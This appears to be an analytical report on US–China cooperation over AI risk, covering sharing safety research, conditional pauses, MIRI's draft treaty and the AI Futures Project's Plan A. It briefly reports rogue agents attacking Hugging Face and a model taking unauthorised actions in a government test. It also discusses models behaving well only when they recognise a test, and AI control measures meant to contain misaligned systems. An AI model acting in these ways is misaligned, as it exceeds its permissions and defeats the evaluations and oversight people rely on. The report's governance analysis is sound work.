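Sharing alignment research could give rivals the biggest advantage. Bucknall and colleagues don't rate alignment as a separate area, but they note that some safety techniques also improve performance. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A reliable way to make AI pursue its developers' aims would be extremely valuable to companies and to militaries that want obedient drones.

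Scientists already share much of their work. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, although Americans do most AI safety research without foreign co-authors. It's hard to predict where open research will lead. For example, in 2015 a team at Microsoft's research lab in China introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI in general.

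The invented two-state game gives a rough idea of how much leakage a country could accept. Suppose both countries race in the more dangerous case, with a 50% risk of catastrophe and an even chance of winning, giving each an expected payoff of 27.5. If sharing halves the risk, a country still gains unless leaks cut its chance of winning below about 30%. If sharing only lowers the risk to 45%, the country loses out if that chance falls below about 44%. Alignment research could therefore be worth sharing despite the leaks, but only if it makes AI much safer.

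### Locks for nuclear weapons

Giving safety technology to an enemy has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both countries saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation. The early devices were so simple that the Americans could explain them without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

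In the game, a gift like this can make sense even if the rival gives nothing back. A country that goes Slow while its rival races at a 40% risk of catastrophe has an expected score of 6. Giving the rival a technique that halves the risk raises that to 8. This gain is barely worth the effort because defeat scores only 10, compared with 0 for a catastrophe. If a catastrophe scores −100 instead, the gift raises the expected score from −34 to −12. People who fear extinction much more than defeat should therefore be much more willing to help a rival avoid accidents.

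The nuclear-lock precedent fits DNA screening and incident procedures better than it fits alignment. A country can explain its screening and incident procedures without revealing how its best models work. Better alignment can make an AI system more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The United States also had a finished device to describe in the 1960s, but nobody yet has a reliable way to align a superintelligence.

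Even a lock on weapons could have encouraged some risk-taking, since a government less worried about unauthorised use may be willing to keep more weapons ready to fire. The concern that safety measures encourage risk-taking applies more strongly to AI.

### What the two governments have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also committing both countries to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The promise was sensible and easy to make, because neither leader had much reason to want a machine to decide, but it would be very hard for either side to check that the other was keeping it.

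At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks but, as Lim and Kok report, didn't formalise them. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, mainly to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams also discussed AI. Bessent proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

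Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
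| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "Super Intelligence", its name for all AI, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". The difference is harmless unless the two governments mean different systems, for example if one thinks the channel covers only the most advanced models.

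ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. That could help if one side mistakes the other's runaway AI for a military cyberattack.

By 17 November, neither government had announced who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would qualify, or what should happen after an alert. Chinese officials knew these questions needed answers. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a possible agenda for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). Under this agenda, the two sides would first discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share,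 and what to do if someone fails to report.

Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

A hotline can also fail for ordinary reasons. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. With AI, companies usually learn of an incident before governments do, but they have no role in the channel so far. The first reports may also be badly wrong. For example, people at first greatly underestimated how many agents had attacked Hugging Face. The governments would therefore need a way to send an early warning and correct it later.

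It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place or, if it did, what it produced. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination and human control. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as set for November, and proposed that the two governments go on to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

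This is a modest result for two and a half years of diplomacy. As one would expect of rivals, the governments have started with some of the least revealing kinds of cooperation, and they have left the most important details open. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, points out that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. This makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", she says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

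### Does cheaper safety speed up the race?

The main objection to cooperating only on safety is that it may let both countries develop and deploy AI faster. Safety problems force developers to delay releases and make customers hesitate to use systems they don't trust. If researchers solve those problems together, racing becomes more attractive.

Supporters of cooperation accept part of this, and even present it as a benefit. Bengio and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting AI agents, so they see progress on these problems as a way to enable innovation as well as a safeguard. Enabling innovation is good for business, but it is also how safety research could intensify a race.

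The two-state game shows how this could happen. In its more dangerous case, both states prefer to go Slow if each trusts the other to do the same. Now suppose that cooperation cuts the risk of catastrophe by the same proportion whether the states race or not:

| | No cooperation | Risk cut by a fifth | Risk cut by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Slow | 66.5 each | 67.2 each | 68.25 each |
| One Fast, one Slow | 60 for the racer, 6 for the other | 68 for the racer, 6.8 for the other | 80 for the racer, 8 for the other |
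| Both Fast | 27.5 each | 33 each | 41.25 each |
| What self-interested states do | Slow if they trust each other, otherwise Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Resulting risk of catastrophe | 5% or 50% | 40% | 25% |

Cooperating on safety makes every outcome safer, but it may also lead the states to a worse outcome. Once cooperation cuts the risk by more than about 18%, a state does better by racing alone than by going Slow together with its rival, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that would have gone Slow at a 5% risk now race at a risk of 25% or 40%, depending on how much cooperation improves safety. The smaller improvement does more harm because it is just big enough to make racing worthwhile but leaves it very dangerous.

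The usual reply is that the two countries are already racing. If they would race whatever happens, halving the risk prevents half of the possible catastrophes without making either country less restrained. In the game, sharing that halves the risk leaves the states worse off only if the chance of both going Slow without it would have been more than about 35%. For sharing that cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold is about 14%.

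In late 2026, a slowdown by both countries looked unlikely. Trump opposed global rules, and the new dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for now, at least for safety work that makes a large difference. It would weaken if a deal to slow down became realistic, unless the deal included a way to punish cheating.

A better reply is that many kinds of cooperation help governments find out how dangerous racing is, rather than making it safer. Suppose a lone racer faces a 40% risk, but both governments believe it is 20%. They will race, because at that level of risk racing always looks better than holding back. If shared test results and incident reports convince them that the risk is above 33.5%, they have a reason to hold back together. So information about danger can slow a race even if better safety techniques would speed it up.

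This works only if the tests are good. Models that recognise a test and behave well during it could lead both governments to believe that racing is safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues make it a research priority to develop evaluations that still work when a model knows it is being tested. This seems a particularly good subject for rivals to work on together.

Some safety methods also help careful developers more than hasty ones because they take time to apply. Suppose such a method cuts the risk from 5% to 1% when both states go Slow, but doesn't help a state that races. Going Slow together is then worth 69.3 instead of 66.5, while racing alone is still worth 60. In the more dangerous case, this slightly lowers how sure a state must be that its rival will go Slow before going Slow itself, from 77% to about 70%.

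Research into verification has a similar advantage, because it could let each country check whether the other is going slowly. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals, though inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a country could hide a flaw in the checking system that would let it cheat. They suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also mention the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

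Governments could therefore start with alerts, red lines, better tests and research into verification, and share the techniques that make racing safer only after agreeing to limit the race. But they may never agree, and both countries would then have raced with worse safety techniques than they could have had.

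## Stopping on condition that the rival stops

Countries can share safety research and still race. A conditional pause would stop the race, but only under conditions its supporters set in advance. They hope these conditions answer the objection that the first country to stop lets a rival win.

A pause can have a reciprocity condition (we stop if you stop), a trigger (we stop if tests show a stated danger) or a release condition (we resume only when AI meets a stated standard). The most detailed proposal combines them.

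### What each condition can do, and how it can fail

Reciprocity is the most direct answer to the complaint, because a country that stops only while its rival does cannot fall far behind. In the less dangerous case of the invented two-state game, each state does better by going Fast whatever the other does. But if each promises to go Slow only as long as the other does, and would notice at once if the other cheated, neither can go Fast alone. They both go Slow, because each then expects 66.5, compared with 38.5 if both go Fast.

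In practice, cheating may go unnoticed for a while. If q is the chance that nobody notices until the race is over, cheating is worth 80q + 38.5(1 − q), which is more than the 66.5 from keeping the deal only if q is above about 67%. So fairly weak inspections could remove the temptation to cheat. A state worried about being cheated needs more assurance, since undetected cheating by its rival leaves it with 8. If one in five violations would go unnoticed, it should accept the deal when it is at least 18% sure that its rival is sincere.

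The weakness of reciprocity is that each side may wait for the other to stop first. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, the race could continue even though everyone sincerely wants to stop. To avoid this, both sides could stop on an agreed date, or one could stop briefly to invite the other to do the same.

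A trigger lets a country keep its lead until there is evidence that carrying on is more dangerous than losing the race. It also lets people who disagree about the risk agree on a plan, because those who think the danger is remote expect never to have to stop. But the evidence will be open to dispute, and the companies that would have to stop often run the tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) objects that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. By the time a test finds one, the dangerous model already exists, so governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train next.

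The best-known release condition is in the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

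A release condition only partly answers the objection that a ban amounts to surrender. It makes the ban a postponement, and countries could still compete in all other kinds of AI, but it doesn't make a rival wait too. The statement also leaves open how many scientists would count as a consensus and how anyone would measure public consent in China. If a government suspects that researchers will never meet the standard, it will treat the pause as permanent, which gives it more reason to cheat or leave.

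### What became of Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that from the policy's first version, in 2023, this meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready before the models reached the next level of capability.

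The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

The new commitments depend on what competitors do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company will delay development in two situations:

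- It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It then delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It then delays until its own precautions are at least as good.

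Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The policy now combines a trigger with a form of reciprocity, so it has the usual weakness of reciprocity.

The trigger is also hard to apply. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, but the estimate is very uncertain, and analysts disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether the company had met the trigger. Anthropic revised the definition in July and conceded that it "has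 proven difficult to operationalize".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such company promises worthless. The second view goes too far, because companies have since paused training without a binding promise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

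An incident is harder to dispute than a forecast, but a pause that waits for one comes after something has gone wrong. OpenAI has since adopted a more precise trigger. Its monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. This could stop a runaway agent, but it wouldn't slow the industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

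Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model has a small condition for ending, which the company itself judges. Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

### A treaty with numbers in it

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team have written a full draft treaty, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The United States and China would sign first and then press other countries to join, because a halt by the two alone would last only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

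The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, inspect sites and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The limits apply to the number of operations (FLOP) a developer uses in training and to groups of chips. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

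| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
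| Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents | May stay outside monitored sites |
| Larger groups of chips | Owners move them to declared sites within 120 days, and governments update the register at least every 90 days |

These limits would restrict new models to less training compute than some existing models used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, used about three times the permitted maximum. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent, since it made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of warships.

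The treaty's limit on chips helps enforce its limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running efficiently, sixteen of these chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered group of chips could therefore do modest experiments but would struggle to train anything the treaty bans.

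Better methods would undermine both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, fewer than two H100s could do in two years what 16 do today, and in five years a training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what now takes more than 10^26. So the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research into training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

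The research ban is probably the hardest part to accept, and Scher and colleagues say they would normally oppose one. To enforce it, governments would keep track of researchers, interview them and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this feasible. A repressive government could abuse these powers, but they reply that an unrestricted race might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and somebody can control it.

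### Enforcement and exit

If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the members would start with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the United Nations. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects, seize chips or destroy data centres. They would have to explain each attack publicly, limit the harm to civilians, and stop once the threat had ended. They could not use an attack as a pretext to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

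This is plausible for most countries but much less so for the United States and China. Because the Council acts by consensus, either of them could block a surprise inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would also rely on its own spies. But if one became convinced that the other was building superintelligence, it could only respond with sanctions or an attack on a nuclear-armed state. At that point Plan S looks a lot like MAIM. It still improves on MAIM by drawing a clearer line, since a large unregistered data centre is easier to recognise than the start of automated research.

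Members would review the treaty every three years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year the other members could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate with them. A superpower determined to race would be unlikely to wait out the year, so the clause is mainly useful against smaller countries and as a warning period when a government leaves for some other reason.

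The draft sets no standard for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might require a mature field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They expect this could take decades. Their list is more specific than the Statement on Superintelligence, but the consensus rule would still let either government prolong the halt indefinitely.

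Scher and colleagues thought their terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once, but warned that delay could make them insufficient. The draft concentrates on training and lets people keep running the models they have, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work of improving AI, so a treaty signed now would also need checks on what existing models are used for. Scher and colleagues expect such checks to be harder and more intrusive.

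MIRI expects governments to adopt all this in stages. They would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. Then they would open secure channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance. Later, they would negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

### Pausing first, then negotiating

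The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States move first. In the sequence Lifland set out in December 2026, the United States pauses AI research and then tries to negotiate Plan S or the group's own Plan A, which would let AI advance slowly under joint supervision. If talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race regardless, the United States resumes research as slowly as it can without losing the race, and tries to slow China down as well. The group calls this fallback Plan B.

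The United States would begin the pause without waiting for China, but would continue it only if China stopped too. This makes the offer more believable than a promise to stop later, since China could see American companies giving up part of their lead. It also limits the time for talks. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. START, the nuclear arms treaty of 1991, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. A full treaty in six months is therefore very unlikely, though the two countries might agree to a temporary freeze while they negotiated the rest.

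In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." His promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible is also conditional, but he did not specify what evidence would meet the condition.

Amodei's later support for a verifiable global freeze narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. He wants China to agree before American companies stop, while Lifland wants American companies to stop first in order to get China's agreement. Amodei also risks little by accepting a condition that he probably thinks nobody can meet. How much is lost by moving first depends on how long it will take to make AI safe. Someone who expects to need many years, as Lifland does, has to get China's cooperation somehow, so losing a few months in the attempt matters little. For someone who thinks a year or two would be enough, those months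 are a large part of the time that the American lead can provide.

### If the pause collapses

Critics of being the first to pause fear that a failed pause would make the race worse. The rivals would be closer together, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead means fewer precautions. Companies might also stockpile chips during the pause, and progress would then jump when it ended.

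The invented game gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning if both countries race now and there is no catastrophe, and that a failed pause cuts this to 60%. A deal that holds is worth 66.5 to it. The table shows how likely a deal must be for pausing first to be the better choice.

| Effect of a failed pause | Racing less dangerous (30% risk) | Racing more dangerous (50% risk) |
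|---|---|---|
| The United States loses part of its lead | 29% | 13% |
| It loses part of its lead, and the risk of catastrophe rises by 10 percentage points | 45% | 27% |

The objection is serious because a more reckless race considerably raises the required chance of success, but it depends on what happens during the pause. If researchers used the time to cut the risk by 10 points instead, pausing first would be at least as good as racing in both cases, even if the talks were certain to fail. A short pause spent on safety work is therefore a much better bet than a long one in which companies just wait.

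A treaty can also make its own later collapse less dangerous. The draft lets the Council cap yearly AI chip production, which would limit stockpiles, and its research restrictions are meant to prevent a backlog of better methods. Even so, a halt lasting decades gives governments many chances to change their minds, which is one reason some people prefer a slow build-up.

### If someone breaks the pact with chips it already has

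A treaty that leaves chips in place also leaves countries the means to break it quickly. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a data centre with 100,000 of them, running equally efficiently, would take less than three hours and would reach 10^26 in about 12 days. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so a government that openly threw out the inspectors could make a lot of progress before anyone had agreed on a response.

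Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed. A country that wanted to break the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would deprive people of existing AI, and because they think monitoring can work. For example, inspectors could insist on slow connections between chips, which allow a data centre to run models but make large-scale training impractical. A country would have to rewire the site before it could start training, and the inspectors would see this.

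Another argument for keeping the chips is that a country that cheats would gain only a short head start, because the other could start racing again within days. If both had destroyed their declared chips, a hidden stock of 10,000 could be decisive. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of about that size, but are less sure about smaller ones.

This reply works better against a secret project than against a superpower that openly breaks the treaty after preparing to do so. The treaty could gradually reduce that danger. AI chips usually last only a few years, so if the Council capped production below the rate at which chips wear out, both sides' stocks would shrink together, and an attempt to build superintelligence would take longer each year.

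## A slow joint build-up under a US–China agreement (Plan A)

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would let the world's stock of AI chips grow perhaps 10,000-fold during the 2030s, in data centres that the United States and China both inspect. MIRI's draft treaty could instead let the stock shrink. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, governments avoid both outcomes by slowing down together, making AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

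*AI 2040* recommends a plan through a story that assumes governments adopt it and then tries to predict what would happen. The group that wrote it, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible account of them succeeding, so it tested its own plan this way.

According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scenario assumes that only the American government is wise, while every other country behaves as its authors think it really would, including by trying to cheat. Alexander contributed some of the writing, so he is not a neutral source. Despite this distinction, many readers could not tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are forecasts.

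### From 2029 to 2040

In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. With one, events go roughly like this:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election. |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and declare their chips. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months. |
| 2030–2033 | The world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year. Companies train better models under a limit that both governments raise together. In 2033 Americans start to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year each. |
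| Mid-2030s | Both governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts. Very large numbers of these AIs work on alignment, medicine and much else. |
| About 2040 | Once researchers are very sure that AIs are aligned, governments hand them control of the most dangerous decisions. Superintelligence follows. |

Alexander explains that in the last step, presidents and party leaders would still run day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, wanted a slower handover. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) agrees and reports that the authors would prefer that too. The dates are provisional, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs of 2040 thought that safe superintelligence needed that long.

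### When capabilities may rise

The US and Chinese governments set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it for both countries at the same time and rate. Before each increase, they have to assess the safety case for the next systems. They also decide which new methods companies may use. Most of the improvement is supposed to come from larger training runs, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can stop new methods from spreading.

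For AIs up to the level of top human experts, the safety case rests mainly on control, meaning precautions that should work even if the AI is misaligned. Guards search people leaving the data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and red teams keep trying to break the security. Nobody expects these precautions to contain a superintelligence, so capabilities stay capped at the expert level while researchers use these AIs to work out alignment.

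One commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the ceiling could hold. With millions of expert-level AIs at work, the commenter would expect superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. The plan forbids the necessary training runs, but it can't stop those AIs from discovering better methods. In the authors' default forecast, superintelligence arrives only about two months after AI that beats top experts.

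The two governments also have reasons not to go too slowly. Alexander notes that the deal is fragile, that a hidden project could eventually succeed, and that steadily improving chips and algorithms would one day allow dangerous training on equipment too small to find. He adds the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and other disasters that good AI might prevent. All four are reasons to finish the build-up within a decade or a few decades.

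### Publishing the research

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* explains how a rule called total research transparency would make nearly all frontier AI research public at once. New models come only from research data centres, which log everything that happens inside. Anyone may ask for the code, the experimental results or the AIs' written reasoning, and anyone may buy computing time there to run experiments on the latest models. Ordinary customers use separate data centres, where most conversations can stay private.

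The models stay secret because their weights would help a hidden project enormously, and anyone who had them could remove the safeguards. Finished models travel over a fast channel to the data centres that serve customers, but under the plan a research site can send the public only about one megabyte per second. At that speed, stealing a one-petabyte model would take about 32 years, which fits Alexander's claim that theft would take decades. A ten-terabyte model would take only about four months, so the protection of smaller models depends more on the public record of everything sent over that connection.

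Openness is meant to solve two problems. One is that companies may sacrifice safety to gain a secret lead. Many researchers think current models' readable reasoning helps safety, yet each company has a motive to look for faster methods that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a competitor finds them first. If every discovery became public immediately, a company would gain no lasting advantage by giving up readability.

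The other problem is concentrated power. The authors fear that even a company that aligned its AI would, for some months, control the world's only superintelligences. If companies shared their methods, those in many countries would reach similar levels of AI capability, and outsiders could check for hidden loyalties or biases. Independent experts could also criticise a company's safety case, whereas today the people with the best information mostly work for that company. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that openness would radically simplify writing and enforcing the rules.

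Plan A acknowledges that hidden projects could also read openly published research. It very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness. It estimates that 47% would leak even if researchers worked inside a secure site and published only edited reports, because people remember what they learn. Reducing leakage to 14% would require keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication. Full openness would therefore leak about 20 percentage points more than the realistic alternative, a secure site with edited reports. Plan A accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects.

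A critic in the launch discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario would punish researchers for spreading new methods. The critic points out that Google published the transformer, the design on which its competitors built their models, and fears that someone will publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that if only Washington and Beijing knew such a method, each could run it secretly, and neither could trust the deal any longer. Kokotajlo's side argued that limits on speech would make the public worse at judging AI risks, though the authors were open to stricter rules if somebody could reduce the harm.

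Publication is also hard to reverse, as a commenter on *AI 2040* objects. Governments can relax secrecy later if it proves unnecessary, but they cannot recall a published algorithm. This is a good reason to start with edited reports and move to full openness in stages, at least for the most efficient methods.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

A deal that multiplies the world's chips needs a way to remove them if the deal fails. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. In the story quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada, within America's. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy those sites before they could be taken.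 The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running.

Under Plan A, both states agree in advance to build in a means of destroying new compute, so that a decade's growth can be reversed. Each country keeps a reserve of chips about equal to what it had before the deal, so that destroying the rest would return both to roughly where they started. MAIM instead relies on each state's ability to sabotage a rival's project from outside.

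### Why the authors prefer it to plans B, C, D and S

The authors compare Plan A with four other courses the United States could take. Mowshowitz summarises them in a line each, and most resemble strategies that other people advocate:

| Plan | What it means | Nearest relative |
|---|---|---|
| A | Make a deal with China to slow down together | |
| B | Fight China, sabotaging rival projects to gain time | A one-sided version of MAIM |
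| C | "Burn the lead": use whatever lead there is for safety work | Pacing |
| D | Race to superintelligence | The hawks' position |
| S | Shut it all down | The treaty drafted by MIRI |

Plans B, C and D all leave the race going. The authors don't expect the winner to have much of a lead, or to give it up voluntarily, and they expect people to lose control of AI if the race continues. Even if people kept control, a few of them would end up with enormous power. Plan S avoids both dangers while it lasts, but the authors think it could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race.

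People can support Plan A and still prepare for its failure. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, worries that some safety advocates now demand that careful companies stop alone, with no plan for what happens if others carry on. He would keep a version of Plan C in reserve, in which the companies that take alignment seriously pause together at the last possible moment, for as long as their joint lead allows, to study AIs just short of superintelligence. He calls this dangerous, but can't think of much better if a global deal comes too late.

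### Would either government sign?

Most critics first question whether such an agreement is politically feasible. In September 2026, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, and Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement of any kind. The summit that followed produced a dialogue and an incident channel, far less than Plan A calls for.

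Plan A argues that China could accept an agreement because it is behind. A verified tie would suit Beijing better than losing, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. The argument is much less persuasive in Washington, because the better the tie is for China, the more the United States gives up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Mowshowitz concedes that if China insists on equality and the United States on staying ahead, there may be no terms that both would accept.

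The best answer is that both governments might come to fear the alternative more. Mowshowitz recalls how quickly lockdowns and huge cash payments went from unthinkable to normal in 2020. A frightening AI incident could similarly make an agreement acceptable, and a government that wanted a deal quickly could use one already drafted. Plan A is therefore worth writing down, though Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, says it probably won't happen, and the group expects the leading AI companies to oppose it strongly.

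### How the deal could decay

Plan A needs about eleven years of cooperation, but it treats eventual collapse as the normal fate of treaties. The START agreements lasted about three decades before breaking down over Ukraine, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Uneven economic growth could also strain the deal. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The scenario addresses this by confining the fastest growth to special zones that all the parties monitor.

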